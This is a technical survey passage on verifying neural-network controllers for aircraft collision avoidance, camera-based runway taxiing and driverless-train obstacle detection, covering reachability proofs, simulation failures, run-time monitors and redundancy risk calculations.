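Proving that a network satisfies a property may do little to show that it prevents collisions. In the third property, the two aircraft are at most 1,800 feet apart and close at 1,940 feet per second or more, so they will meet in less than a second. A strong turn moves the aircraft sideways by only about 20 feet in that time. If both are at the same altitude, they will have a near collision even though the network satisfies the property. Researchers define a near collision for this system as a horizontal distance of less than 500 feet with no vertical separation.

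Safety depends on whether the earlier advisories prevented the situation. Reachability analysis addresses this by computing a set that contains every state the closed loop can reach from given starting states. If no state in the set is a collision, the system is safe for all the given starting states.

Clavière and colleagues applied this to the ACAS Xu networks with both aircraft at the same altitude. An intruder appears 8,000 feet away and flies straight at 600 feet per second, while the aircraft with ACAS Xu flies at 700. In a head-on encounter, the network has less than six seconds before the distance falls to 500 feet. The analysis repeats four steps for each second of flight:

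1. Start with a box, meaning a range for each position and heading, and the turn command now in force.
2. Calculate a larger box that contains every state the aircraft could be in at any moment during the next second, and check it for collisions.
3. Pass the starting box through the network, using interval methods, to get a range for each of the five scores.
4. Treat every advisory that could have the lowest score as possible, and continue with a separate box for each.

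The number of boxes could grow fivefold every second, so the method keeps at most five boxes by merging similar ones that share a command. Merging never loses a reachable state, but it adds states that the aircraft can't reach.

The researchers divided the starting positions and headings into 198,764 cells. When the proof failed for a cell, they split it into eight smaller ones, up to twice. After about 12 days of computing, they had proved the system safe for 90.3% of the starting states. The remaining 9.7% may include states that lead to collisions, or the proofs may have failed only because the boxes were too large. Most of the failures occurred when the intruder approached from the front left or front right, where the proofs covered only about 75% of the starting states.

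This result is stronger than any of the ten properties because it concerns the outcome that matters and covers every moment of the encounter. It also shows where the proof fails, so Clavière and colleagues suggest switching to a more robust controller when an encounter starts outside the proven region. However, the result holds only for fixed speeds, level flight and an intruder that never turns.

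### Working backwards from a collision

In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) tried to cover the full range of speeds. They assumed perfect sensors, an aircraft that follows each advisory instantly, and an intruder that flies straight. A real system has to handle much harder conditions, but it should at least be safe under these.

A slight change to the system makes it round positions, speeds and headings to a grid before the network uses them. The network then receives only a finite number of different inputs, so the verifier can run it on each one instead of analysing its units, whatever the network's size or design.

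The search starts from the near collisions, which Bak and Tran divided into 1,267,200 groups. For each group, the algorithm calculates where the aircraft must have been one second earlier if a particular command was in force, then runs the network to check whether it would have issued that command there. If it would have, the algorithm goes back another second; otherwise, that branch ends. When every branch ends, the rounded system is safe. If a branch reaches a point where the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet (ten nautical miles) apart, an ordinary encounter can lead to a near collision.

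The algorithm usually found such an encounter in less than a minute. Bak and Tran then replayed the encounters with the original networks, without rounding, and the near collisions still happened.

In one case, the intruder was fast and the aircraft with ACAS Xu was slow. The system ordered a turn as soon as the intruder came into range, but the aircraft could not get clear in time. A longer range might solve this, so the fault may lie in the design rather than in the network. In a more worrying case, the intruder was approaching from behind and the aircraft was already moving away from the intruder's path, but the system turned it back, causing a near collision that would not have happened without ACAS Xu.

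A third case lasted 159 seconds and involved a fairly slow intruder. A few seconds before the near collision, the advisory changed from weak left to strong right. At that moment, the intruder's direction passed through the point directly behind the aircraft, which the system can represent as either +180 or −180 degrees. One of the network's inputs therefore jumped from one end of its range to the other, although the physical situation had hardly changed. Bak and Tran consider this jump a likely cause.

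The rounded system was proved safe when its own aircraft flies at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second (about 1,100 to 1,300 km/h). The proof took 32 minutes and 3.7 million cases. Those speeds are faster than an airliner cruises, so the proof is of little use to most drones. At 950 to 1,000 feet per second, the search found another near collision in the original system.

The proof applies only to the system with rounded inputs, and Bak and Tran note that it does not show that the original system is safe. The analysis also checks for collisions only once a second, so two aircraft approaching at a combined 2,400 feet per second could pass through the 1,000-foot-wide danger zone between checks. Clavière and colleagues' method covers the time between checks, and Bak and Tran say theirs could be extended in a similar way. Neither limit affects the near collisions Bak and Tran found, which occur in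 the original system.

Simulation would probably have missed many of these cases. Bak and Tran ran 100 batches of 1.5 million random encounters at constant altitude, and each batch contained 17 near collisions on average. When the aircraft started with vertical separation and then lost it, the average fell to 0.07, so more than nine in ten batches would be expected to contain none. In the near collisions among these 150 million vertical encounters, the aircraft using ACAS Xu never flew faster than 343 feet per second, but the backward search found a near collision at 964 feet per second.

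The finding shows that the networks could satisfy dozens of verified properties and still steer an aircraft into a near collision. It does not show that the table-based ACAS Xu is unsafe, and the paper's title limits the claim to an "early prototype".

Bak and Tran's rounding makes the network behave like a large lookup table again, but the computer generates the entries as needed instead of storing them. The method also avoids many of the arithmetic rounding problems in ordinary verification, because it runs the actual network. This advantage depends on the onboard computer performing the additions in the same way as the computer that ran the analysis.

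### How likely is a collision?

A yes-or-no answer about safety is less useful when the aircraft can behave unpredictably. An intruder that always makes the worst possible move may be able to cause a collision whatever the other aircraft does. The system would then fail reachability analysis, however unlikely those moves were.

*Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (Katz, Julian and colleagues, 2021) therefore calculates an upper limit on the probability of a near collision. (The lead author is Sydney Katz, not Guy Katz of Reluplex.) The paper uses a related system, VerticalCAS, which tells an aircraft to climb or descend. Its networks have five layers of 25 units. In the paper's model, the aircraft responds one second late and accelerates in the wrong direction 20% of the time after an alert. The intruder randomly accelerates up, down or not at all.

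They divided the possible situations into cells and used a verifier to find every advisory that the network could give somewhere in each cell. If P(c) is the limit for cell c, then

P(c) = the largest value, over those advisories, of Σ pᵢ · P(cᵢ),

where pᵢ is the probability of the i-th movement and cᵢ is the most dangerous cell to which that movement could lead. Cells that contain a near collision have P = 1. The calculation repeats until the values settle. Because it always assumes the worst advisory and the worst next cell, the result can be too high but not too low.

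Smaller cells reduce this overestimate. In a test with the intruder descending at a fixed rate, the limit was an uninformative 1 with 340,000 cells, 0.372 with 2.3 million and 0.0268 with 12 million. The networks were the same throughout, so most of the apparent danger came from the analysis.

For the complete model, the limit on the probability of a near collision was 0.0605 from the worst starting situation 40 seconds before the aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally. The calculation took about ten days. The guarantee is weak because, by itself, it would ensure less than one near collision in a billion flight hours only if an aircraft entered such an encounter no more than once in about 60 million hours. It also depends on the assumed probabilities, which would need evidence from real pilots and aircraft.

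The researchers ran a similar calculation for the original table and found only slightly lower probabilities in the cases they compared, so much of the calculated risk does not come from replacing the table with networks. The work also exposed an error in the input limits used to generate the networks' policy.

Evans and Armellin (2026), in *Sample-Free Safety Assessment of Neural Network Controllers via Taylor Methods*, use a different method of closed-loop analysis for spacecraft. They insert a guidance network into the spacecraft's equations of motion and express an outcome, such as its closest distance to a target, as a polynomial in the starting position and velocity. Calculating the polynomial's largest and smallest values, and allowing for its error, bounds the outcome for a whole region of starting states without simulating each one.

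The polynomial is accurate only near the point it is built around. If it has degree n and the region has size r, the error is at most C · rⁿ⁺¹ for some constant C. With a fifth-degree polynomial, halving r therefore cuts this limit by a factor of 64, provided C does not grow. The software keeps splitting regions until the error is small enough. Evans and Armellin apply the method to a rendezvous in orbit and a transfer from Earth to Mars. The method needs smooth motion and a smooth controller, so it would not apply directly to ACAS Xu, which jumps between five advisories.

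### Keeping the table, or guarding the network

*Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System* (Damour et al., 2021) proposes handling a network's errors by falling back on the original table. Engineers can use a verifier to compare the two region by region, and the aircraft uses the network where they agree and the table elsewhere. The combined system then makes the same decisions as the table, so closed-loop evidence about the table applies to both.

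This aim is more modest than proving that a network prevents collisions, and more achievable. It works because ACAS Xu has a complete reference to compare the network with, which a camera-based system lacks. The engineers still have to define what counts as agreement for inputs between the table's grid points. Any error in the table also remains, as the wrong engine nozzles did in the F-15's data. The memory saved depends on how often the network and the table disagree. If the aircraft had to keep even 5% of a 2 GB table, it would need 100 MB, over 30 times as much as the networks.

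In *Flight Test of a Collision Avoidance Neural Network with Run-Time Assurance*, Cofer and colleagues (2022) instead flew a network with monitors that could take control away from it, an application of the Simplex principle. A flight test shows that the sensors, network, monitors and aircraft work together, which no proof about a network can establish. But it can include only a limited number of encounters, so it provides little evidence about rare failures.

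As in the "Have Leash" design, the monitor can calculate the separation without a camera. Falling back safely is harder for an aircraft than for a train, because an aircraft can't stop in flight. In Clavière and colleagues' head-on encounter, an aircraft making a strong turn needs about 5.2 seconds to move 500 feet sideways, and in that time the distance between the two aircraft shrinks by about 6,800 feet. If the intruder first appears 8,000 feet away, the monitor has roughly one second to reject the network's advisory and start the turn.

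## Steering an aircraft on the ground from camera images

TaxiNet, an experimental system that Boeing developed for a research project of the US defence agency DARPA, takes camera images as input, whereas the collision avoidance networks receive a few physical quantities, such as distance and speed. A camera on the aircraft's right wing points ahead along the runway or taxiway. From each image, a neural network estimates the aircraft's distance from the centreline in metres (the cross-track error) and the angle between its direction and the centreline (the heading error). A simple control law turns these estimates into steering, so the network supplies part of the process model and a conventional controller acts on it.

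### From an image to a steering angle

Researchers have studied several networks that do this job. Boeing's network has 24 layers, five of them convolutional, and takes colour images of 360 by 200 pixels, or 216,000 values. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, tested it on 11,108 images from Boeing. On average, its estimates were off by 1.2 m in position and 7.9 degrees in heading.

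Julian, Lee and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing*, designed a much smaller network, with only 32 ReLUs, that verification tools could handle. They cropped the sky and the aircraft's nose out of each image, reduced it to 8 by 16 grey pixels, and shifted its brightness so that every image had the same average. Using one image per second, the network steered a simulated Cessna at 5 m/s in 400 runs under four kinds of cloud. After the first 20 seconds, the aircraft was never much more than 1 m from the centreline.

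Another Stanford study uses the control law

φ = −0.74p − 0.44θ,

where p is the estimated cross-track error, θ the estimated heading error and φ the steering angle. The aircraft then moves according to

new p = p + v · Δt · sin θ

new θ = θ + (v/L) · Δt · tan φ,

where v is the speed (5 m/s), L is the distance between the front and back wheels (5 m) and Δt is the time step.

Suppose that angles are in degrees, steps last one second and positive values are to the right. An aircraft 3 m to the right of the centreline and pointing 5 degrees to the right gets the command

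φ = −0.74 × 3 − 0.44 × 5 ≈ −4.4 degrees.

During the next second the aircraft drifts another 0.4 m to the right, while its heading error falls to 0.6 degrees. One step later it points about 2 degrees to the left and starts to return.

Suppose that both estimates are too far to the left by the average errors of Boeing's network. The controller receives a position of 1.8 m to the right and a heading of 2.9 degrees to the left. It computes a steering angle of −0.1 degrees, so the aircraft continues towards the edge with almost no correction. This example combines one team's control law with another team's network, but it shows how ordinary errors in the estimates can cancel the steering correction even when the control law is correct.

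### What goes wrong in the simulator

Boeing required TaxiNet to keep the aircraft within 1.5 m of the centreline. Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, tested whether it did in a flight simulator, varying the time of day, cloud, rain and starting position. Because the aircraft could start up to 8 m from the centreline, they gave it ten seconds to come within 1.5 m and required it to stay there until the 30-second run ended.

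In over 4,000 random runs, TaxiNet met the requirement 55.2% of the time and left the runway 9.1% of the time. When the researchers repeated failed runs with the true position and heading in place of the network's estimates, the controller met the requirement every time, so all the failures came from the network.

Some of TaxiNet's failures had obvious causes. It did badly in dim early-morning light, and it veered off the runway where a crossing runway interrupted the painted lines. More surprisingly, it also did badly at two or three in the afternoon under a clear sky. The researchers noticed that the aircraft's own shadow entered the picture shortly after noon and moved across it during the afternoon. When they turned off shadows in the simulator, the fluctuations in performance disappeared. A tyre mark on the runway, which they had also expected to matter, had a negligible effect.

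They then retrained the network on new sets of images, each the same size as the original.

| Training images | Runs that met the requirement | Runs that left the runway |
|---|---|---|
| Original set | 55.2% | 9.1% |
| Random sample of the test conditions | 82% | 3.9% |
| Even spread over the test conditions | 83% | 0.6% |
| Extra images from the runway's start and the intersection | 86% | 0.5% |

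The last network did better than the previous two at the intersection, where it still typically strayed by several metres, but worse along the rest of the runway. In another experiment, the researchers added intersection images to the training set of the network that had scored 82% and trained it further, and its score fell to 73%. Fixing one known failure can therefore cause others. Fremont and colleagues say that a 14% failure rate is not good enough for a safety-critical system, and that TaxiNet is a prototype that nobody intends to deploy.

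Much smaller changes to the image can make the network steer the aircraft off the taxiway if they are precisely chosen. Julian and colleagues found no way to do this by changing each pixel by up to 0.027 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. With changes of up to 0.028, they found a sequence of 26 altered images that did it, and with changes of up to 0.04, a sequence of 11. Random changes of up to 0.035 never moved the aircraft more than 5 m from the centreline, so ordinary camera noise of that size is unlikely to have the same effect.

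The search also exposed a weakness that does not depend on an attacker. When the researchers replayed one of the sequences from different starting points, the aircraft reached the edge only if it crossed the centreline in a gap between two painted dashes.

### The set that nobody can write down

Ruling out further failures would take a proof like those for ACAS Xu, where the inputs to search were simply a range for each of five quantities. For TaxiNet, let I(s) be the set of all images that the camera could produce when the aircraft is in state s, meaning a particular position and heading. The property to prove is then:

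for every permitted starting state, and for every image in I(s) at each step, the aircraft stays on the runway.

Engineers can define the runway's edges and the aircraft's motion, but they can't define I(s), the set of images the camera could produce in state s, because nobody has a complete list of the things that can change a picture of a runway. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (Cai, Fan and Bak, 2024) gives an equivalent for cars, "all images with a car that is 5 meters ahead". The phrase is easy to understand, but it isn't a mathematical statement. Without a definition of I(s), "safe for every valid input" has no formal meaning for a camera-based system.

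Replacing I(s) with every possible image would make the proof fail on pictures that no camera will ever take, because nearly all possible images are random noise with no correct position or heading. Dividing the inputs into cells is also impractical, because even if each pixel of an 8 by 16 image had only two ranges, dark and light, there would be 2¹²⁸ cells, or about 3 × 10³⁸.

A proof that a network is robust to small changes in one image is useful against noise but not against shadows, which change many pixels by a large amount. Researchers have instead tried other ways of handling I(s), the camera image produced when the aircraft is in state s. They have modelled it with a second network, replaced it with measured error rates, or left it undefined and checked each image during operation.

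### A second network in place of the camera

Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, replaced the camera with a generator, a network that produces images. They trained it as part of a generative adversarial network, in which a second network learns to distinguish generated images from real ones and the generator learns to produce images that the second network misclassifies as real. For the real images, they used 10,000 simulator pictures from a 200-metre stretch of runway, reduced to 8 by 16 pixels.

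The generator takes four numbers: the aircraft's position, its heading, and two "latent" variables that stand for everything else that can change the picture, such as whether a centreline dash is visible. Its output goes directly into the network that estimates position and heading. Together they form one larger network with four inputs, each with a known range, which a verifier can analyse:

position, heading, z₁, z₂ → generated image → estimated position and heading → steering angle

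The researchers divided the aircraft's positions and headings into 16,384 cells. For each cell, a verifier calculated the smallest and largest steering angles that any generated image could cause. The researchers then used these angles in the equations of motion to find which cells the aircraft could reach next.

The analysis proved that an aircraft starting anywhere on the runway stays on it if the initial heading error is reasonably small. The result was inconclusive for aircraft that start near an edge and point away from the centreline, probably because they have too little room to turn. With an initial heading error below 10 degrees, the aircraft always reached a small region near the centre within 16 seconds and stayed there, wherever on the runway it started.

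This proof about a camera-based loop covers only images that the generator can make. To see how much that leaves out, Katz and colleagues calculated the distance from each training image to the closest image the generator could produce. They did this for two versions of the generator. One made only images of the gaps between centreline dashes, and the distances showed that it matched the training set poorly. A proof based on that version would have been mathematically correct but would have left out much of the runway.

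The version of the generator that Katz and colleagues used matched the training images well, but those images came from one short stretch of runway. They left other weather and times of day to future work, and these conditions caused many of the failures that Fremont and colleagues found. Katz and colleagues narrowed the range of the latent variables after their first results, because the generator often made unrealistic pictures near the limits. They checked that this barely affected the match with the training images, but it shows that the specification can be adjusted. Their safety property is also weaker than Boeing's requirement, because it allows the aircraft to be up to 10 m from the centreline rather than 1.5 m.

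The method also has trouble with larger networks, because it overestimates where the aircraft can go. Suppose the aircraft is on the centreline with a heading error between 0 and 1 degree, and the estimates are perfect. With one-second steps, the control law removes 44% of the heading error, leaving between 0 and 0.56 degrees. The original method calculates the range of steering angles separately from the range of headings, so its result includes an aircraft at 1 degree that does not steer and one at 0 degrees that steers as if it were at 1 degree. This gives a range from −0.44 to 1 degree, 2.6 times as wide as the true range. The method then rounds the result up to whole cells, which adds to the overestimate at every step.

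Cai and colleagues reduced both errors by including the equations of motion in the combined network and analysing several steps at once. On the taxiing problem, the original method's final region was 175% larger than theirs. They also applied both methods to an emergency braking system whose images have about 3,000 pixel values, 24 times as many as in the taxiing problem but far fewer than the 216,000 in each image for Boeing's network. For the braking system, the original method could not prove that any starting state was safe, while theirs could at least analyse sets of states.

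The number of pixels that differ between a generated image and a real one does not determine whether they produce the same steering. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) therefore tests the generator by comparing the perception network's estimates from generated images with those from held-out images, for both taxiing and emergency braking. The comparison uses the median and the middle half of the estimates, so it reveals little about the rare images that matter most for safety. The study applies its verification only to the braking problem, which it describes as still open.

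### Measured error rates in a model of the loop

Păsăreanu and colleagues measured how often Boeing's network makes each kind of error and used those rates, instead of a model of the images, in their model of the moving aircraft. To keep the model small, they sorted positions into five classes and headings into three. The table shows how the network classified the heading in the 11,108 test images.

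| True heading | Estimated left | Estimated straight | Estimated right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left (2,101 images) | 95.7% | 4.3% | 0% |
| Straight (7,035 images) | 30.4% | 67.5% | 2.1% |
| Right (1,972 images) | 10.7% | 37.7% | 51.6% |

In the model, the aircraft has a true position and heading. At each step, the model picks an estimate of these at random according to the measured rates, the controller steers left, right or straight on, and the aircraft moves to its next state. A program called a probabilistic model checker then calculates the chance of reaching an error, which the researchers define as moving more than 8 m from the centreline or turning more than 35 degrees away from it.

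An aircraft that is on the centreline but points right should turn left, but the network may mistake its heading for left or its position for left of the centreline. Multiplying the measured rates gives a 9.5% chance that the controller turns the aircraft further right, which counts as an error. For an aircraft that starts on the centreline and points straight ahead, the same calculation gives about a 2.6% chance of an error within three steering decisions. These figures describe a crude model and do not predict how the aircraft will behave, because the real controller makes finer adjustments.

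The method uses only the network's outputs, so it works for a network of any size. It produces a probability that engineers can compare with a target, but that probability is an estimate from a limited number of images. In the table, the network never mistook left for right in 2,101 images, but by the 3/n rule the true rate could be as high as 0.14%. Păsăreanu and colleagues calculated confidence intervals to allow for this uncertainty. They had to leave out errors that never occurred in the data, and even then could analyse only very short runs within their two-hour limit.

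A more serious problem is that the test images must be representative of those the aircraft will encounter. Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, split Boeing's images into bright and dark ones to examine this assumption. The network classified the heading correctly in 91.25% of the bright images but in only 53.87% of the dark ones. In dark images taken when the aircraft was on the centreline and pointing straight ahead, the network classified the heading as left more often than straight.

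The researchers built a separate model for each lighting condition and calculated the probability that the aircraft would stray too far from the centreline within 40 steps. In these calculations, the aircraft had at least a 90% chance of starting on the centreline and pointing straight ahead.

| Light in the first and last 20 steps | Highest probability of error |
|---|---|
| Bright, then bright | 3.0% |
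| Bright, then dark | 32.3% |
| Dark, then bright | 36.8% |
| Dark, then dark | 55.1% |
| Both kinds of image pooled | 30.7% |

The pooled figure is ten times too high for a bright day and far too low for a dark one. It would be right only if the light changed at random from one step to the next. An engineer with only the pooled figure could not tell that restricting the aircraft to bright conditions would remove most of the risk.

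Watson and colleagues also give a rule for changing light. If the chance of an error is at most ε in each stretch of taxiing, whatever the light, then over k stretches it is at most

1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ.

The rule requires each stretch to end in a range of states from which the same limit applies. If ε is 1%, the limit over ten stretches is 9.6%.

Splitting the data by condition helps only with conditions that somebody has thought of and photographed. The model also treats the network's errors within each condition as independent, which is unlikely to be true. If the aircraft's shadow causes a wrong estimate, the shadow will probably still be there in the next image. This makes long runs of wrong commands, the kind that take an aircraft off a taxiway, more likely than the model predicts.

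### Checking each image during the taxi

A monitor can check images as they arrive, which avoids the need to determine in advance which images are possible. *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) describes a set of monitors for Boeing's taxiing system, based on the Simplex principle. The first estimates the cross-track error from GPS velocity, and the second finds the centreline with conventional image processing. If neither is available, a third uses measurements of the aircraft's acceleration. A selector chooses the monitor with the most reliable current estimate, and the system commands the aircraft to continue, slow down or halt, depending on where it is and where it would stop.

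These monitors only have to keep the aircraft on the runway, whereas the network has to hold it within 1.5 m of the centreline, so a monitor accurate to a few metres may be good enough. The monitors also have time to act, because an aircraft that leaves the centreline at 10 degrees and 5 m/s takes more than 11 seconds to travel 10 m sideways. Unlike an aircraft in flight, it can stop, although a stationary aircraft on a runway is a hazard to others. Cofer therefore also lists avoiding unnecessary stops among the requirements. Ordering the aircraft to slow down first gives the network a chance to recover.

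A fourth monitor checks whether the current image resembles the training data. After the system has slowed or stopped the aircraft, this monitor helps determine when the network can resume normal operation. It can't replace the position monitors, because the network's output can be wrong for an image that resembles the training data and correct for one that doesn't.

To demonstrate the design, the developers trained one network only on morning images and ran it at four in the afternoon. They trained another only on afternoon images and ran it at noon. Both times, the monitors intervened to keep the aircraft safe. The related paper *Run-Time Assurance for Learning-Based Aircraft Taxiing* (2020) also presents the system as a demonstration. Cofer does not report how often the monitors missed failures or raised false alarms, and a safety case would need both rates.

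Such rates can be calculated for a different monitor, which Păsăreanu and colleagues added to Boeing's network. It detects patterns in the network's inner layers that accompanied large errors on a separate set of 5,554 images. One pattern, made up of eight conditions on individual units, occurred in 755 of those images, and the network's error exceeded 1 m or 5 degrees in all of them.

The monitor rejected 1,983 of the 11,108 test images (17.9%). It rejected 34% of the images for which the network chose the wrong heading class and 11% of those for which it chose the right one. Some of the correctly classified images may still have been worth rejecting, because an estimate can be several degrees out and remain in the right class. Although the monitor missed about two-thirds of the wrong headings, using its error rates in the three-decision calculation above reduces the chance of an error from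 2.6% to 1.2%.

The monitor can't stop the aircraft at every rejection, because at one image per second it would do so about every six seconds. In the model, the system takes another image after each rejection and aborts only after ten rejections in a row. If rejections were independent, this would happen about three times in 100 million attempts. But if dirt or a shadow caused the first rejection, it may well cause the next nine, and at 5 m/s the aircraft would cover 50 m in the ten seconds this takes. The monitor also detects only errors that resemble earlier ones, so a new kind of image might match none of its patterns.

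A monitor can also choose between networks. *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System* (He and Schumann, 2023) tested two taxiing networks with a simulated patch of dirt on the lens. The first was more accurate overall but failed when the dirt was in certain places, while the second was less sensitive to dirt. The monitor switches to the second network when it detects dirt in one of those places, and to a conventional fallback if neither network is suitable. The paper does not report how reliably the monitor detects the dirt.

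Researchers have recently tried to give the controller a measure of the network's uncertainty. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) uses a simulated taxiing task with 15 possible states and images of 240 by 320 pixels. In conformal prediction, the network's output becomes a set of possible states, which engineers make large enough to contain the true state in, say, 95% of cases. A "shield" can then block actions that would be unsafe in any of those states. For camera-based landing, *LARD 2.0* (2026) cites a similar combination of calibrated uncertainty and run-time monitoring. Engineers calibrate the system on labelled images, so the 95% figure holds only if the images in service resemble them. A system calibrated on a mixture of bright and dark images could meet the target overall and still miss it on the dark ones.

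## Detecting obstacles for driverless trains

On a driverless train on an open main line, a trained network checks camera images for anything on the track, and conventional software decides whether to brake. TaxiNet has a similar division of work, but the train has to detect obstacles much farther ahead. At 120 km/h, with braking of 0.7 m/s² and a reaction time of 2 seconds, it needs about 860 m to stop.

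### Grades of automation

Railways describe automation in four grades, which Foreste and Viacava (2025), in *Safety analysis for ATO functions*, define roughly as follows.

| Grade | What the train does by itself | What people on board do |
|---|---|---|
| GoA 1 | A separate protection system guards against the driver's mistakes | A driver drives |
| GoA 2 | Drives and stops | A driver starts the train, watches the track and can take over |
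| GoA 3 | Departs, drives and stops | An attendant may work the doors and can take over in an emergency |
| GoA 4 | Everything | Nobody on board is qualified to operate the train |

The big step is from GoA 2 to GoA 3, because nobody in the cab is watching the track any more.

Metros became driverless without neural networks. Fully automatic lines have run since the 1980s, starting in Kobe and Lille, as Boucault, Bahloul and colleagues note in *Machine Learning Algorithm in Railway Safety Critical Applications*. The trains exchange information with equipment along the track, so they don't have to read signals. Barriers and platform screen doors keep people off many of these lines, so designers can treat unexpected obstacles as negligible.

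An autonomous main-line train is supposed to run on existing, unmodified tracks. It has to read signals designed for human eyes, and it may meet a walker, a fallen tree or a car stuck on a level crossing. A trained network would be used to recognise all of these in images.

### Keeping the learned part small

In *A Stochastic Approach to Classification Error Estimates in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Peleska, Brüning and colleagues (2023) propose using machine learning only for perception, because engineers already know how to certify conventional train control. Planning, control and braking remain conventional software that engineers specify completely in advance.

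The design also leaves the existing signalling to keep trains apart. An interlocking, the system that controls points and signals, gives each train permission to travel as far as a certain place. Automatic train protection brakes the train if it goes too fast or too far. The obstacle detector only has to find things that the signalling doesn't detect.

When the detector reports an obstacle and its distance, fixed rules determine the train's response. If the obstacle is far away, the train slows with its ordinary brakes to give the obstacle time to move, and stops if it doesn't. If the obstacle is too close for the ordinary brakes to stop the train in time, the train uses its emergency brakes. If the detector itself fails, the train stops and waits until a remote operator or a driver takes over.

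Each detector has two channels and a voter. Each channel is a camera with software that reports "obstacle" or "no obstacle". One channel could use a trained network and the other conventional image processing. The voter reports an obstacle if either channel does, and signals a fault if the channels disagree for long.

Peleska and colleagues conclude that freight and metro trains built this way could be certified today. They exclude high-speed passenger trains because existing obstacle detectors are reliable enough only up to 120 km/h.

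Confining the learning to one component makes the rest of the train easier to certify, but that component remains just as critical because the braking rules depend on its output.

### The Bremen risk assessment

Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska (2023), in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System for GoA 4*, calculate how often a detector on a slow freight train would miss an obstacle. Their limit is 10⁻⁷ misses per hour, the maximum for SIL 3. They consider this strict enough because a freight train collision endangers fewer people than a passenger train collision.

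The assessment has five steps:

1. A fault tree lists the ways in which one two-channel module could report a clear track when there is an obstacle.
2. Statistical tests estimate how often each channel misses an obstacle.
3. Another test checks whether the two channels miss obstacles independently.
4. A Markov model combines the channels and the voter to give the module's miss probability.
5. Three modules feed a second voter, which brakes the train unless all three report a clear track.

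In the second and most original step, the researchers divide the images that the network recognises as obstacles into classes. Two images belong to the same class if one can change continuously into the other without the network's output changing. The danger is a further class of obstacles that the network doesn't recognise.

To look for it, they use the coupon collector's problem, which asks how many packets a collector must buy to get every type of coupon. If type i turns up with probability pᵢ, the expected number of packets is

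E = ∫₀^∞ [1 − (1 − e^(−p₁x)) · (1 − e^(−p₂x)) · …] dx.

With ten equally common classes, E, the expected number of images needed to see every class at least once, is about 29. Adding an eleventh class that accounts for one obstacle in 1,000 raises E to about 1,000. Engineers therefore assume an unrecognised class with some probability p_u, calculate how many images they would need to find it, and test that many. If no such class appears, Gleirscher and colleagues conclude with a stated confidence that the list of classes is complete.

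That conclusion is slightly too strong, because the test only rules out missing classes at least as common as p_u. The 3/n rule also still applies, so a random sample needs about 3/p_u images for a 95% chance of including a class that common, whatever the engineers know about the network's other classes.

The assessment doesn't report results from applying this test to an actual detector. It takes its miss probabilities from published work, which suggests that neither kind of channel currently misses fewer than 2% of obstacles, and uses 4% for both in its main example. If the channels miss obstacles independently, the module misses

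0.04 × 0.04 = 0.0016,

or 16 obstacles in 10,000. Hardware and voter faults hardly change this figure. The researchers assume that the train meets an obstacle or a degraded image twice every 24 hours, so the rate for one module is

(2/24) × 0.0016 ≈ 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ per hour.

The paper prints 6 × 10⁻⁵, which doesn't match its own factors, but both figures are hundreds of times too high. With three modules, the result is

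(2/24) × 0.0016³ ≈ 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour,

nearly 300 times better than the limit. Gleirscher and colleagues conclude that such a detector is already certifiable, even if it uses only cameras.

The redundancy makes unnecessary stops more frequent, because any one of the six channels can stop the train. If each channel raised a false alarm once in 100 hours, at different times, the train would brake unnecessarily about every 17 hours. The assessment covers only missed obstacles.

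### What has to be independent

The calculation multiplies six miss probabilities of 4% each, which is valid only if the misses are independent. The table lists the underlying assumptions, with hypothetical examples of what could make them false.

| What has to be independent | Support in the assessment | What could break it |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware faults in a module's two channels | Separate cameras, processor boards, wiring and power supplies | A branch hits the front of the train and damages both cameras |
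| Misses in bad weather | At least one channel should notice a blank or noisy picture and report a fault | Light haze hides a distant person but leaves nearby objects clear |
| Misses by the two channels' software | A statistical test of which pixels each channel relied on | Both channels need contrast, and the person wears grey |
| Misses by the three modules | Different training and different image software, with no test described | All the training sets lack the same kind of obstacle |
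| Images used in the tests | Random selection from a large database | The database contains many frames of the same staged scene |

The pixel test doesn't show that the two channels' misses are independent. For each image, an algorithm finds the pixels that were essential to each channel's answer, and a chi-squared test checks whether the two sets of pixels are statistically related. If they aren't, the researchers infer that the misses are independent too. But one channel may recognise people by their legs and the other by their heads, and both may still fail at dusk.

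A constructed example shows how much this matters. Suppose that 10% of obstacles appear in poor light, where each channel misses 31% of them, and that each channel misses 1% of the rest. The overall miss rate is still 4%:

0.1 × 0.31 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.04.

Suppose also that the six channels are perfectly independent within each kind of light. All six then miss

0.1 × 0.31⁶ + 0.9 × 0.01⁶ ≈ 8.9 × 10⁻⁵

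of the obstacles. At two obstacles a day, that comes to 7.4 × 10⁻⁶ misses per hour, about 74 times the limit and more than 20,000 times the published result. Nothing about the individual channels' average performance has changed. As with the bright and dark taxiway images, the average conceals the conditions in which the errors cluster.

### Misses that all the channels share

Even a small share of common-cause misses can cancel most of the benefit of redundancy. If three channels each miss one obstacle in 1,000 and their misses are independent, all three miss the same obstacle one time in a billion. If 1% of each channel's misses are obstacles that all three overlook, they jointly miss at least one in 100,000, which is 10,000 times as many. Adding a fourth channel that overlooks the same obstacles would not lower this minimum.

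By the same reasoning, the Bremen design can tolerate very little overlap between its modules' misses. At two obstacles a day, a limit of 10⁻⁷ misses per hour allows all three modules to miss the same obstacle 1.2 times per million obstacles. One module alone misses 1,600 per million, so the other two may share no more than about one in 1,300 of its misses. An overlap of 1% would give 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ misses per hour, 13 times the limit.

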